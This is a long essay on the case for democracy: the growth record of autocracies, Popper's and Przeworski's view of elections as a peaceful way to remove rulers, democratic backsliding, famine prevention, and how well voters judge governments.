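Economists agree much more about the spread of growth rates under each form of government than about the average. The Maddison Project compiles estimates of national income going back centuries. In its figures for 1990 to 2009, with each country classified by its government at the start of the decade, incomes fell in 28 per cent of autocratic decades and 7 per cent of democratic ones. Growth above 10 per cent a year was also more common in autocracies, occurring in 5.5 per cent of their decades and 0.6 per cent of democratic ones. The collapse of the Soviet economy accounts for some of the declines, and oil for some of the booms. Autocracies are also poorer on average, and growth is more erratic in poor countries. Still, the spread was wider among autocracies in every period since 1800 except 1900 to 1939, when war and the Depression hit several democracies hard.

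*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, which uses data on more than 180 polities from 1789 onwards, reports that economic outcomes vary more under autocracy than under democracy, both between countries and within the same country over time. The variation within countries is stronger evidence, because a country's climate and mineral wealth stay much the same when its government changes. Imam and Temple's *Political Institutions and Output Collapses* studies how 123 developing countries moved between growth, stagnation and collapse from 1971 to 2016. Growth was more likely to last under democracy, and collapses were more likely to deepen under autocracy.

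Blattman and his co-authors divide autocracies into two kinds. In a personalist autocracy, such as Mobutu's Zaire or Saddam Hussein's Iraq, one person or a small elite holds power. In an institutionalised one, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, a party, a legislature or the army's structure constrains the leader. From 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. One percentage point of extra annual growth makes a country 64 per cent richer after fifty years. When the economists found that autocracies did worse than democracies after allowing for other differences, personalist regimes accounted for the gap. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago notes in its summary of the work that whether this penalty appears at all depends on how one measures personalism.

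### Leaders who died in office

If autocracies are a gamble, the ruler should be much of the reason. This is hard to test by watching what happens when leaders change, because economic trouble often causes the change. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders since 1945 who died in office from illness or accident. They left out assassinations, which might have economic causes. The most common cause of death was heart disease, and the timing of a heart attack does not depend on the state of the economy.

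For each death, the economists compared the country's average growth in the five years before and the five years after, and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country. The changes had a variance 31 per cent greater than normal. The effect vanished when the economists pretended the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, as it should if the deaths were responsible. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

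The figure was 2.1 points in autocracies, and there was no detectable effect in democracies. Only 22 of the deaths took place in democracies, so a modest effect there could easily have gone undetected. But the pattern within autocracies supports the idea that constraints matter, because leaders had large effects where there were no political parties and no detectable effect where parties existed.

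Across all 57 cases, the average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero. China grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after him, and Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent after him, but other countries lost a good leader and did worse. One would expect this pattern if the quality of each new autocrat were a matter of chance.

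These estimates suggest that the invented example exaggerated the stakes. If a good autocrat is one standard deviation above average and a bad one is one below, growth is 4.1 per cent or −0.1 per cent a year. After thirty years, income is 3.34 times its starting value under the good autocrat and 0.97 times under the bad one. The average is 2.15 and the geometric mean 1.80, against 1.81 for a democracy growing steadily at 2 per cent. The gamble still has the higher average, but the cautious person is now almost indifferent. This assumes that autocracies grow as fast as democracies in a typical year, and the record suggests that personalist regimes do not.

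### China and Singapore

Defenders of autocracy can reasonably reply that nobody proposes to install a ruler like Mobutu. In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel A. Bell argues for what he calls political meritocracy, in which officials rise through examinations and decades of performance in lower posts, and only people who have governed a city or province well can reach the top. He argues that elections reward candidates for appealing to today's voters, who often know little and have no reason to consider future generations or foreigners. His main examples are Singapore and China, though he admits that China falls well short of the ideal, with corruption a particular problem. He favours elections for local government.

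Much of the support for this argument comes from the economic record. China has grown faster for longer than almost any country in history and has about a sixth of the world's people, yet it counts as one country among 175 in the cross-country comparisons. That weight is too small if the question is how many people have escaped poverty, and under what kind of government. Knutsen (2026), in *Business case for democracy*, accepts that autocracies may be better at building up savings and investing in infrastructure.

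One answer is that people pick these examples after the results are in. As Knutsen points out, admirers of autocratic development once cited Stalin's Soviet Union, then Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea, and now China. The Soviet Union no longer exists, and Taiwan and South Korea have become democracies. In 2009 the columnist Thomas Friedman, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, praised one-party government "led by a reasonably enlightened group of people". His praise depends on the rulers being enlightened, which nobody can guarantee when choosing a form of government.

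China's own history shows why. The party that presided over the boom also presided over Mao's collectivisation, with its vast famine, and the Cultural Revolution. Bell could fairly answer that the selection system he admires took shape after Mao, and that the proper comparison is between democracies and institutionalised autocracies. His case holds up quite well on that comparison. Blattman and his co-authors found no robust difference in growth between the two. Sen, Pritchett and colleagues (2016), in *Democracy versus dictatorship?*, found that party-based autocracies beat democracies when growth speeds up but do not limit the damage when it slows down.

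So the record of growth supports Churchill's remark against personalist rule, but does not show that institutionalised autocracy is worse than democracy. Nor does it show that institutionalised autocracies do better on average, as we would expect if careful selection of rulers were worth giving up elections for. Singapore is a doubtful example of such a regime, because the People's Action Party, which has governed since 1959, has had to win regular elections. Its opponents complain with reason that the contest is unequal, but its leaders know they can lose seats.

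China's leaders face no such vote, and the limits on their power last only as long as the party upholds them. Blattman and his co-authors say that Xi Jinping, like Vladimir Putin, has systematically removed the checks on his own power. If they are right, China is moving towards the kind of autocracy with the worse record. In March 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the Chinese presidency.

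## Removing a government without violence

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* during the Second World War and published it in 1945, two years before Churchill's speech. He argued that political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to focus on who should rule. They had given answers such as the wise, the people or the workers, as though the problem would be over once the right group held power. Popper believed that rulers had seldom been better than average and had often been worse. He wanted to ask instead how people can organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

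In *On the Theory of Democracy*, which Der Spiegel published in 1987, Popper wrote that there are only two forms of state, those in which people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those in which they cannot. Most people call the first kind democracies and the second dictatorships, but he did not think the names mattered. East Germany called itself a democratic republic, while Denmark and the United Kingdom were monarchies whose voters could dismiss the government. He also denied that the people rule in a democracy, since governments rule everywhere and the people have only a "majority power of dismissal". Popper called Churchill the greatest statesman of the century, but Churchill's claim that the people should "continuously rule" belongs to the theory that Popper wanted to replace.

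Popper's defence of democracy needs only the claim that a mistake should not be permanent, which is weaker than the claim that voters choose well. If voters throw out a good government and put in a bad one, they can throw out the bad one too. In the invented example of a gamble on an autocrat, the cautious person's choice depended on whether a bad ruler would last thirty years or ten, and regular elections make the shorter spell much more likely. Popper added that a government has a strong incentive to keep people content if they can dismiss it, though this point, unlike his main argument, depends on whether voters can tell good governments from bad.

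Popper thought the theory favored voting systems that tend to produce two large parties, because a clear defeat forces a party to face its mistakes. Under proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, a governing party can lose its majority, remain the largest party and stay in office through a deal with a small one. But a governing party can also come first and lose office under this system, as Law and Justice did in Poland in 2023, because its opponents together had a majority.

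### Choosing governments by coin toss

Popper's distinction between two kinds of state doesn't explain why a government with an army would leave office when voters dismissed it. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, who grew up in communist Poland, has spent much of his career on that question. He has described democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. In 2023, Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, explained that the puzzle is why the losers accept defeat.

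Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) defends the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that democracy is simply a system in which rulers are chosen by competitive elections. He assumes that people want to avoid settling their conflicts by violence, and that some conflicts of interest and value will remain however long people discuss them. He then leaves out the voters to see how far the prospect of a change of government can prevent violence on its own.

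Suppose a coin toss, not necessarily a fair one, decides whether the government stays or goes. The winners take as much for themselves and their supporters as the constitution allows, and toss the same coin again when their term ends. Nobody can reward or punish them, so they have no electoral reason to govern well. Both sides may still prefer to abide by the coin. The losers might gain in the short run by rebelling, but they are better off waiting if their chance of winning a later toss is good enough and the prize is large enough. The winners might gain by refusing to toss again, but may be better off leaving than provoking an uprising.

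The bargain holds if each side expects more from continuing to toss the coin than from fighting. As an invented example, suppose the benefits of each term in office are worth 1 in total, the winners take 70 per cent, and both sides value each term at 80 per cent of the one before it. All the terms from now on are then worth 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. With a fair coin, today's losers get 0.3 now and can expect half of everything afterwards, for a total of 0.3 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.3. Suppose also that each side has an even chance of winning a fight and taking everything permanently, but fighting destroys a tenth of the total. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, so the losers wait. In the table, one number changes at a time.

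| Winners' share | Government's chance of winning the next toss | Losers' value from waiting | Losers' value from fighting | What the losers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 2.30 | 2.25 | Wait |
| 90% | 50% | 2.10 | 2.25 | Fight |
| 70% | 90% | 1.94 | 2.25 | Fight |

So the losers fight if the winners take too much, or if the government is nearly certain to win again. They tolerate more when fighting is more destructive. If it destroyed a fifth of the prize, a fight would be worth only 2.0, and the losers would accept winners who took 90 per cent, but they would still fight if the coin favoured the government nine times out of ten.

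If both sides know how a fight would end, they could divide everything accordingly instead of tossing a coin. Przeworski argues that they toss the coin because no agreement can cover everything that might happen. Somebody has to decide whatever the agreement leaves out, and a permanent ruler would use those decisions to grow strong enough to break it. The two sides therefore settle what they can in a constitution and take turns deciding the rest.

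### What voting adds

Przeworski thinks elections keep the peace by showing how strong each side is. If all citizens were equally strong and equally well armed, the side with more votes would probably win a war, so both sides could learn the likely result by counting votes. Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician, thought societies had adopted majority rule to give authority to the stronger side. Przeworski does not think voting works by creating a duty to obey. Fairness may give people a reason to accept defeat, but he knows of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes them comply.

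Przeworski admits that professional armies have weakened the link between votes and force, since a small number of soldiers can defeat many voters. But people still learn from an election who feels strongly about what, and how many might resist if the government took too much or cancelled the next vote, information that dictators need secret police to gather.

*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) gives voters a different role. In its model, leaders fear coups by rivals within the ruling elite, and voters have no force. A leader who loses an election can stay in office, but doing so reveals something about him, and voters will never re-elect him. He can then no longer use elections to share power peacefully with his rivals, and has to face their coups. That can be enough reason for him to leave. If a coin toss decided who held power, there would be no voters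 to punish a leader who ignored the result. He would suffer only if the rivals went back to an arrangement that was worse for everybody, and they would be tempted to strike a new deal instead.

The model fits countries that hold contested elections and have few other restraints on their rulers. The economists cite sub-Saharan Africa, where the number of countries holding competitive elections rose from 9 of 47 between 1985 and 1989 to 38 between 1990 and 1994. Voters replaced eleven incumbents in the later period, although most of these countries were still far from full democracy.

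### When the bargain fails

Rulers have to consider what will happen to them if they lose power. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, recalls telling a reformer in the Polish communist party that the party would lose a competitive election. The man answered that the important thing was "what we would lose". A ruler who expects prison or exile will try hard not to risk defeat.

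The stakes also seem to depend on how rich a country is. Przeworski calculated in 1999 that a democracy with an income per head below $1,000 (in 1985 international dollars) had an expected life of about eight years, and one between $1,001 and $2,000 about eighteen. No democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level when its army took over in 1976. Przeworski (2021), in *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History*, found one exception since then, Thailand in 2014, in about 1,300 years of democratic government above that level. His explanation is that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty, so losing an argument over economic policy hurts them less.

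Losers also need a real chance of winning next time. Democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds over two thirds of the seats in the legislature. Without that chance, the losing side may turn to violence, as happened in Northern Ireland. The Ulster Unionists won every election to its parliament from 1921 until the British government suspended it in 1972. The Catholic minority could not expect to do better at the next election and had little reason to be patient, though the violence of those last years had other causes too.

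A country that has changed its government peacefully is more likely to do so again, because a party that has lost power and survived knows what defeat involves. Przeworski counted 423 periods of regular elections between 1820 and 2008. In 214 of them, constitutional government broke down before any change of party in office. Of the 156 periods with one change, 26 ended before a second. None of the 18 with more than six changes broke down. Part of this pattern must be selection, since countries with peaceable parties will have more changes of government whether or not anyone learns from them.

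Combining this record with income, Przeworski put the chance of a constitutional breakdown in the United States in 2020 at about one in a billion. The losing candidate then refused to concede, a crowd invaded Congress, and 40,000 troops surrounded the winner's inauguration. Constitutional government survived, but Przeworski knew of nothing similar in a long-established democracy. He suspects that the missing factor was polarisation, which makes even a modest change of policy feel intolerable. In 1960 about 5 per cent of American partisans would have been displeased if a son or daughter had married a supporter of the other party. By 2010 the figure was 49 per cent among Republicans and 33 per cent among Democrats.

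### Elected governments that make themselves hard to remove

Removing governments peacefully is a recent practice. In the lecture slides *Democracy*, Przeworski (2024) counts 555 elections since the Second World War that led to a transfer of power, and 320 coups. In 1801, the United States became the first country where a governing party handed power to its opponents after losing an election. As of 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had such a transfer.

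Coups against elected governments have become rarer, though not as rare as Przeworski suggested when he told Kempf (2025), in *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic*, that there had been only two since 1997, both in Thailand. Soldiers also overthrew elected governments in Mali in 2012 and Myanmar in 2021. The more common danger now is democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens voters' means of removing it, for instance by packing the courts, having its allies buy up newspapers or taking control of the body that runs elections.

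Przeworski describes two ways an elected government can entrench itself. Voters may like it enough to let it do so. Or it may give itself more advantages than the majority will tolerate, and then need still more to avoid losing. In either case, opponents who protest early seem to be rejecting an election the government has just won, but if they wait, it may be too strong to stop.

He nevertheless thinks that talk of a general crisis is mistaken. He has had second thoughts about his 2019 book *Crises of Democracy*, mainly because far-right parties have joined or led governments in Italy, Austria and Sweden without trying to prevent their own removal. In Gultasli's 2026 interview *Professor Przeworski*, he says that democracy is "truly in danger" in the United States, but that the threat is largely specific to that country. He also says that there are more democracies than ever.

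The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which asks thousands of scholars to score countries on hundreds of attributes, is much more pessimistic. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 no longer are. The most common tactic is media censorship, used in 32 of the 44 countries, followed by repression of civil society, used in 30.

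Hungary has fallen furthest. V-Dem rated it a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010, but since 2018 has rated it an electoral autocracy, a country whose elections are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. V-Dem puts Serbia, India and Mexico in the same category. In the United States, its measure of Congress's power to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while its measures of elections held steady. Popper's test depends on elections, so Americans can still remove their government by that standard, though a legislature that cannot restrain a president may also be unable to protect the next election from him.

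The report's 28 cases do not quite support its inference that a democracy is more likely to break down than to survive once it begins to decline, because they cover only declines still in progress. They omit South Korea, whose decline ended after its institutions defeated an attempt at martial law in 2024, and Türkiye, whose decline ended in a stable autocracy.

Przeworski dismisses V-Dem's measurements as "a figment of the imagination". He claims that there are more democracies than ever, but V-Dem's count peaked at 95 in 2016 and stood at 87 in 2025. That is a modest fall, and V-Dem accepts that the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Its most alarming figure, that 74 per cent of people live in autocracies, is largely due to its reclassification of India, which has almost 1.5 billion people. If V-Dem is right about Hungary, though, a democracy has broken down in a country much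 richer than Argentina was in 1976, and Przeworski's income threshold is less secure than he supposes.

In 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán's government out, contrary to many forecasts. The result supports Przeworski's view and counts against calling Orbán's Hungary an autocracy, at least if an autocracy is a country whose voters cannot remove their rulers. It does not show that Hungary's elections were fair, since a government can tilt an election heavily and still lose. It is also weak evidence about Venezuela, where Maduro stayed in office after losing the 2024 election.

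These cases show a difficulty with Popper's division of states, which is that nobody can be sure voters are able to remove a government until they have done so. Botswana held regular elections from the 1960s onwards, and the same party won every one until 2024. Political scientists could not agree whether the country was a democracy, because its rulers had never had to decide whether to leave office. When the party lost in 2024, it gave up power.

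### When a majority votes for tyranny

Plato thought democracy tends to end in tyranny because the people raise a champion who becomes their master. Popper turned this into what he called the paradox of democracy. If the majority ought to rule, and the majority decides that a tyrant should rule, then anyone who believes in majority rule seems bound both to accept the tyrant and to oppose him.

Popper avoids the contradiction because his theory aims to prevent tyranny, not to give the majority whatever it wants. Voting is one of the institutions that serve this aim. A democrat in his sense accepts majority decisions to keep those institutions working, but remains free to think the decisions wrong and campaign against them. If a majority votes to abolish the institutions, the democrat has no duty to go along with it, and the vote would show only that no method of preventing tyranny is foolproof.

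The contradiction is gone, but somebody still has to judge when a vote threatens the institutions. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski (2024) recalls that West Germany banned its Communist Party, and that Algeria's rulers called off the second round of an election in 1992 because Islamists seemed likely to win. "Who is to decide that we are committing suicide?" he asks, and offers no answer. The Algerian case is a reason not to decide too readily, because the cancellation led to a civil war that killed perhaps 100,000 people or more, and elections are meant to prevent such bloodshed.

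Majorities rarely choose tyranny knowingly. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party in Turkey has never won one in a parliamentary election. El Salvador comes closer. Nayib Bukele won re-election in 2024 with more than four fifths of the vote, despite a constitutional ban on consecutive terms, and the next year his party's legislature abolished the limits on re-election. Salvadorans may not think they have given anything up, since they would vote for him anyway, but they won't find out whether they have until they want him to go.

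### Rights, equality and public debate

Many critics think the minimalist conception requires too little. A country could hold fair elections and still persecute a minority, leave children homeless or decide everything without serious public discussion, and the critics do not want to call such a country a democracy.

Przeworski replies that elections require many rights. Losers have a real chance of winning next time only if they can speak, publish, organise and meet, and if neutral officials count the votes. He therefore thinks the conception is less minimal than it looks. It still leaves out rights that elections don't need. He calls a French immigration law that restricted the rights of non-citizens racist and repulsive, but will not call it undemocratic, because a freely elected parliament passed it.

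He values equality highly and says his biggest disappointment with democracies is their failure to reduce economic inequality. He still leaves equality out of his definition of democracy because other people do not share that value. If one party stands for liberty and another for equality, they need a way to settle which will prevail for now, and a definition that already favours one side cannot provide it. He makes a similar argument about public debate. Discussion can clarify the reasons for a decision, but it can also harden disagreement, and if people still disagree after all the reasons have been given, they have to vote.

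The narrow definition also helps parties that disagree on policy to work together. Poland's opposition parties disagreed deeply about abortion, but before the 2023 election they agreed to restore fair democratic competition first and argue about it afterwards. If they had insisted that democracy includes the right to abortion, or excludes it, they could not have formed an alliance.

This is a strong reply to people who want to write their own policies into the meaning of democracy. It works less well for inequality, because Przeworski himself blames the influence of money over politics for much of the public's dissatisfaction. If rich donors can decide which parties can compete, money affects the chance of removing a government, and some limit on it belongs among the preconditions he already accepts. Minimalists then have to argue about how much inequality is compatible with a competitive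 election, and people who disagree about equality will disagree about that too.

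## Noticing and correcting mistakes

Popper's argument requires only that voters can dismiss a government. Many defenders of democracy make the stronger claim that democracies are good at noticing when a policy or government has gone wrong and replacing it. If they are right, democratic procedure limits how long a bad ruler lasts and also improves policy over time, because governments find out about their mistakes and have a reason to fix them.

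People harmed by a policy complain, and newspapers and opposition parties spread the complaint. The government starts to fear losing office, and it either changes the policy or is voted out. The process then repeats with the next policy.

Britain corrected the mistake of the poll tax without voters having to remove the government, because the government feared that they would. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government introduced the tax in England and Wales, charging almost every adult in an area the same amount, whatever their income. Millions of people did not pay, a demonstration in London ended in a riot, and the Conservatives lost safe seats at by-elections. Many Conservative MPs concluded that they would lose the next general election, and that November they forced Thatcher out. Her successor, John Major, announced the end of the tax within months and won the 1992 election.

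Governments respond most to complaints from voters they need. The tax had started a year earlier in Scotland, where people had objected just as strongly. The Conservatives held only 10 of the 72 Scottish seats, so they had little to lose there, and they went ahead in England and Wales anyway.

### Policies as experiments

The American philosopher John Dewey gave the best-known defence of this process of noticing and correcting mistakes in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Experts may understand housing or farming better than the public does, but they do not live with the results of every scheme they design. Dewey therefore wanted people to treat policies as experiments and revise them based on what happened.

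The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed this idea in a 2006 article on how democracies acquire knowledge. She compared Dewey's account with two mathematical arguments for group decisions, one of them the jury theorem, and preferred Dewey's because it explains more of what democracies do. Citizens know different things, discuss a question before they vote, and get feedback through later elections and protests. On this account, dissent remains useful after a vote because it may be the first sign that the majority got something wrong.

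Her test case was a set of community forestry groups in South Asia that largely excluded women from their decisions. Women gathered much of the firewood and fodder, so they knew how a ban on gathering would affect a household and which rules people would have to break. Groups run only by men made their rules without this knowledge. However often they voted, the feedback loop would still fail, because the people who felt the effects had no way to complain.

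Festenstein's *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy* examines the disputed question of whether Dewey thought democracy was good at finding the truth. On one reading, he did not think political questions have correct answers for voters to discover, and he thought a policy succeeds if the people who live with its results are satisfied with them on reflection. This view suits error correction fairly well, since people can notice that a policy harms them without knowing which policy would be best. It helps less when people disagree about whether a policy has done harm, as landlords and tenants usually do about rent control.

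In *The Priority of Democracy*, the political scientists Knight and Johnson (2007) begin from that kind of disagreement. People differ in their interests, values and attachments, so they will always argue about which institutions to share, and almost anything can be organised in more than one way. A city can leave its buses to private firms, run them itself or regulate them through an agency. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who reviewed the book that grew out of the article, argues that people can hardly ever know in advance which institution will suit a problem, or when changed conditions will make one that used to work fail. They need to experiment, with a way to monitor the experiments and decide when to stop them.

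Knight and Johnson give this second task to democracy. They claim that voting is the best way to decide who should run the buses and to review that decision later, though not that it is the best way to run them. A market cannot provide this review, because it reflects the wishes of paying customers but not those of people who gave up waiting for a bus.

This argument is conditional. In *Defending The Priority of Democracy* (2013), a reply to critics on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Knight and Johnson say there is no reason to expect any institution, including democracy, to work well unless certain conditions hold. One critic, in Crooked Timber's *Democratic legitimacy and democracy's priority* (2013), asked whether people who value democracy for its results will stand by it when the results look poor. This is a serious objection to any claim that democracy always produces good results.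 Under the error-correction argument, democracy only makes bad results end sooner than they otherwise would, and people living through them may reasonably want more than that.

### Famine

The best-known evidence that democracies correct their mistakes concerns famine. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. In his account, famines kill the poor, who can no longer afford food, and a government can save them cheaply by giving them an income, for example through paid public works. Governments differ in whether they make the effort, and Sen argues that one facing elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers "cannot help but make such an effort".

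Every part of the loop was missing in China's famine of 1958 to 1961. Nearly 30 million people died while the policies responsible stayed in force for three years. Local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, so the leadership believed it had grain to spare. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policies in 1959, Mao dismissed him. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes Mao later conceding part of the point: "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below." He meant discussion within the party's system and did not propose elections that the party could lose. In India, a famine killed about 3 million people in 1943, under British rule, but there has been none on that scale since independence, even in severe droughts.

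Comparing Indian states tests Sen's mechanism more closely than counting famines does, because the states all belong to one democracy and share its constitution. Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, found that state governments did more to distribute food and pay for relief after crop failures and floods where more people read newspapers and where politicians were more accountable to voters.

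The critics' main counterexample is also Indian. Drought struck Bihar in 1966 and 1967, and one survey found that average intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. According to Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, official figures imply about 50,000 extra deaths in 1966 and 175,000 in 1967, in a state of roughly 50 million people. Some demographers think these figures are too poor to establish that there were any. Either way, the political response was discreditable. India's central government at first refused to accept how bad things were, and the state government would not declare a famine before an election. It lost, and the new government declared one on 20 April 1967. Most of the grain that then arrived came from the United States.

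Bihar counts against Sen's claim that a democratic government has to act. It counts less against the claim that democracies correct their errors, because voters removed a government that had denied the problem and the next one admitted it within months. The correction came too late for many people, but China took much longer to correct its error, and far more people died there.

Plümper and Neumayer explain why an elected government might fail to relieve a famine. Relief helps the hungry, but other people pay for it through taxes or higher food prices, and they vote too. If the hungry are a small enough minority, a government can lose fewer votes by doing nothing than by acting. Plümper and Neumayer predict that democracies will have some famine deaths, though fewer than autocracies, and will act more decisively when famine threatens a larger share of the population and foreign food aid is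 plentiful. Data on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000 support these predictions.

Sudan fits the theory well. It had competitive elections and a free press in the late 1980s, but the terrible famine of 1986 to 1989 was in the south, which had too few seats in the assembly and little newspaper coverage. Malawi's 2002 famine has a different explanation. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, finds that it happened despite a free press, plural institutions and a government that paid close attention to food. He blames worsening relations with the foreign donors on whom a weak state depended, so even a government that notices a mistake and wants to correct it may lack the means.

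The World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa*, by the graduate student Raffael Hueberli, lists 22 African famines since independence. Thirteen took place under autocracies without meaningful elections, eight under autocracies with unfree ones, and one in an electoral democracy, Nigeria in 2016, where Boko Haram had cut off the north-east. None took place in a liberal democracy. The figures give some support to Sen's view, but less than they seem to. Africa has had few liberal democracies, and 17 of the 22 famines happened during armed conflicts, which are more common under some governments than others. The list also does not count Sudan's famine as a democratic one, so the result depends heavily on who classifies the governments.

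Sen's rule that no functioning democracy has had a famine has survived partly because its defenders can say that any democracy with a famine was not a functioning one. The weaker claim that democracies have had few famines holds up well. The worst famines of the twentieth century happened where the victims could not vote or publish.

### A model of voters and rulers

Famine is the easiest case for error correction because starvation is visible and nobody defends it. Most mistakes are harder to judge, and a small model illustrates how much correcting them depends on the voters. Suppose every ruler is permanently either good or bad. At each election, voters have probability *q* of correctly judging which kind they have. They keep a ruler they think is good and remove one they think is bad. Any replacement is good with probability *g*.

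A country with a bad ruler gets a good one at the next election if the voters see the problem and the replacement is good, which has probability *qg*. A country with a good ruler gets a bad one if the voters are mistaken and the replacement is bad, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *g*). In the long run the moves in each direction balance, so the share of time under good rulers, *S*, satisfies *S*(1 − *q*)(1 − *g*) = (1 − *S*)*qg*. Solving for *S* gives

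*S* = *qg* / (*qg* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *g*)).

If half of all replacements are good, *S* equals *q*. The table uses that assumption. A spell is an unbroken run of terms under rulers of one kind, and may include several rulers.

| Chance that voters judge correctly (*q*) | Time under good rulers | Average spell under bad rulers | Average spell under good rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 5.0 terms | 3.3 terms |
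| 0.5 | 50% | 4.0 terms | 4.0 terms |
| 0.6 | 60% | 3.3 terms | 5.0 terms |
| 0.75 | 75% | 2.7 terms | 8.0 terms |
| 0.9 | 90% | 2.2 terms | 20.0 terms |

When *q* = 0.5, voters judge rulers no better than a coin toss would, and elections don't change the average quality of rulers. But elections do limit a spell under bad rulers to four terms on average, when it could otherwise last indefinitely. A country that picked one ruler by lot and kept that ruler for ten terms would have an even chance of ten bad terms. With elections, the chance is about 4 per cent. Good spells also end sooner, but a cautious person would accept that in exchange for shorter bad ones. If bad rulers were better than good ones at looking good, *q* could fall below 0.5, and elections would then make the average ruler worse.

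In the model, the odds of having a good ruler equal the odds that a replacement is good multiplied by the odds that voters judge correctly. If only one replacement in four is good, voters who are right three times in four will have a good ruler just half the time. The way parties choose their candidates therefore matters as much as voters' judgement.

The model leaves out fear of defeat, which can make a bad ruler behave better, as it made the Conservatives drop the poll tax. It also treats *q* as a single number for the whole electorate. The jury theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a majority can be right more often than a typical voter. Anything that informs or misleads many voters at once, such as a newspaper or an AI system, can also change *q*.

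### How well voters judge governments

Nobody can measure *q* directly, because that would require an agreed list of good and bad governments. Political scientists have instead studied retrospective voting, in which people reward or punish a government for how things went while it held office. Hart and Matthews, in *Quality Control*, count it among the most widespread regularities in political behaviour. Incumbents tend to win in good times and lose in bad ones. But luck can also make times good or bad, and if voters cannot tell luck from skill, they may react strongly to events and still judge governments hardly better than a coin flip would.

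In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, the political scientists Achen and Bartels (2018) defend a famous test of this from their book *Democracy for Realists*. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Holidaymakers stayed away, leaving 75 per cent of rooms in shore resorts empty at the height of the season. Some people blamed President Woodrow Wilson for not solving the problem. After allowing for how each county had voted in 1912, Achen and Bartels found that Wilson's share of the vote that November was about 3 percentage points lower than expected in the four counties that lived on beach tourism. They called this blind retrospection because no president controls sharks.

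Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point in the county where it happened, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The New Jersey result also became smaller and less certain when they made other reasonable choices about which counties to include. They then ran the same comparison between coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state elections without a shark attack. The gap was as large as in New Jersey in 32 per cent of these elections and statistically significant in 27 per cent, whereas a sound test would give a significant result by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

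Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general sway elections, since most attacks ruin nobody's business and nobody blames the president for them. They said they had left out Essex County because its Democratic boss, Jim Smith, had fallen out with Wilson and worked against him in 1912. They also argued that the false alarms elsewhere showed only that many things influence elections.

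They are right that 97 mostly obscure attacks do not test a claim about attacks that ruined a region's summer and that people blamed on the president. Their last answer is weaker. If coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones for unrelated reasons, one such swing in 1916 is poor evidence that sharks caused it, and Fowler and Hall do not need to identify the actual cause. Political scientists still disagree about the case, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) takes it up again. A similar claim, that college football results sway American elections, is also disputed, and *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, argues against it.

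Droughts are better evidence because they are common and hurt many people. Achen and Bartels studied droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century and concluded that voters usually punish the president's party for them, though the size of the effect varied a good deal. Fowler and Hall did not challenge this finding.

However, voters can have good reason to punish a government after a disaster. *Learning about Voter Rationality*, by Scott Ashworth and his co-authors, examines what such reactions can show about whether voters are rational. Suppose that voters know little about their governor and are mildly inclined to keep him. In a quiet year they learn nothing and re-elect him. A flood shows them whether he maintained the levees, and if he did not, they vote him out. Governors will then lose more often after floods even though nobody blames them for the rain. Indian voters seem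 to reason partly like this. In a study that Blattman quotes on his blog, they punished the ruling party for bad weather, but fewer did so when the party responded vigorously to the crisis.

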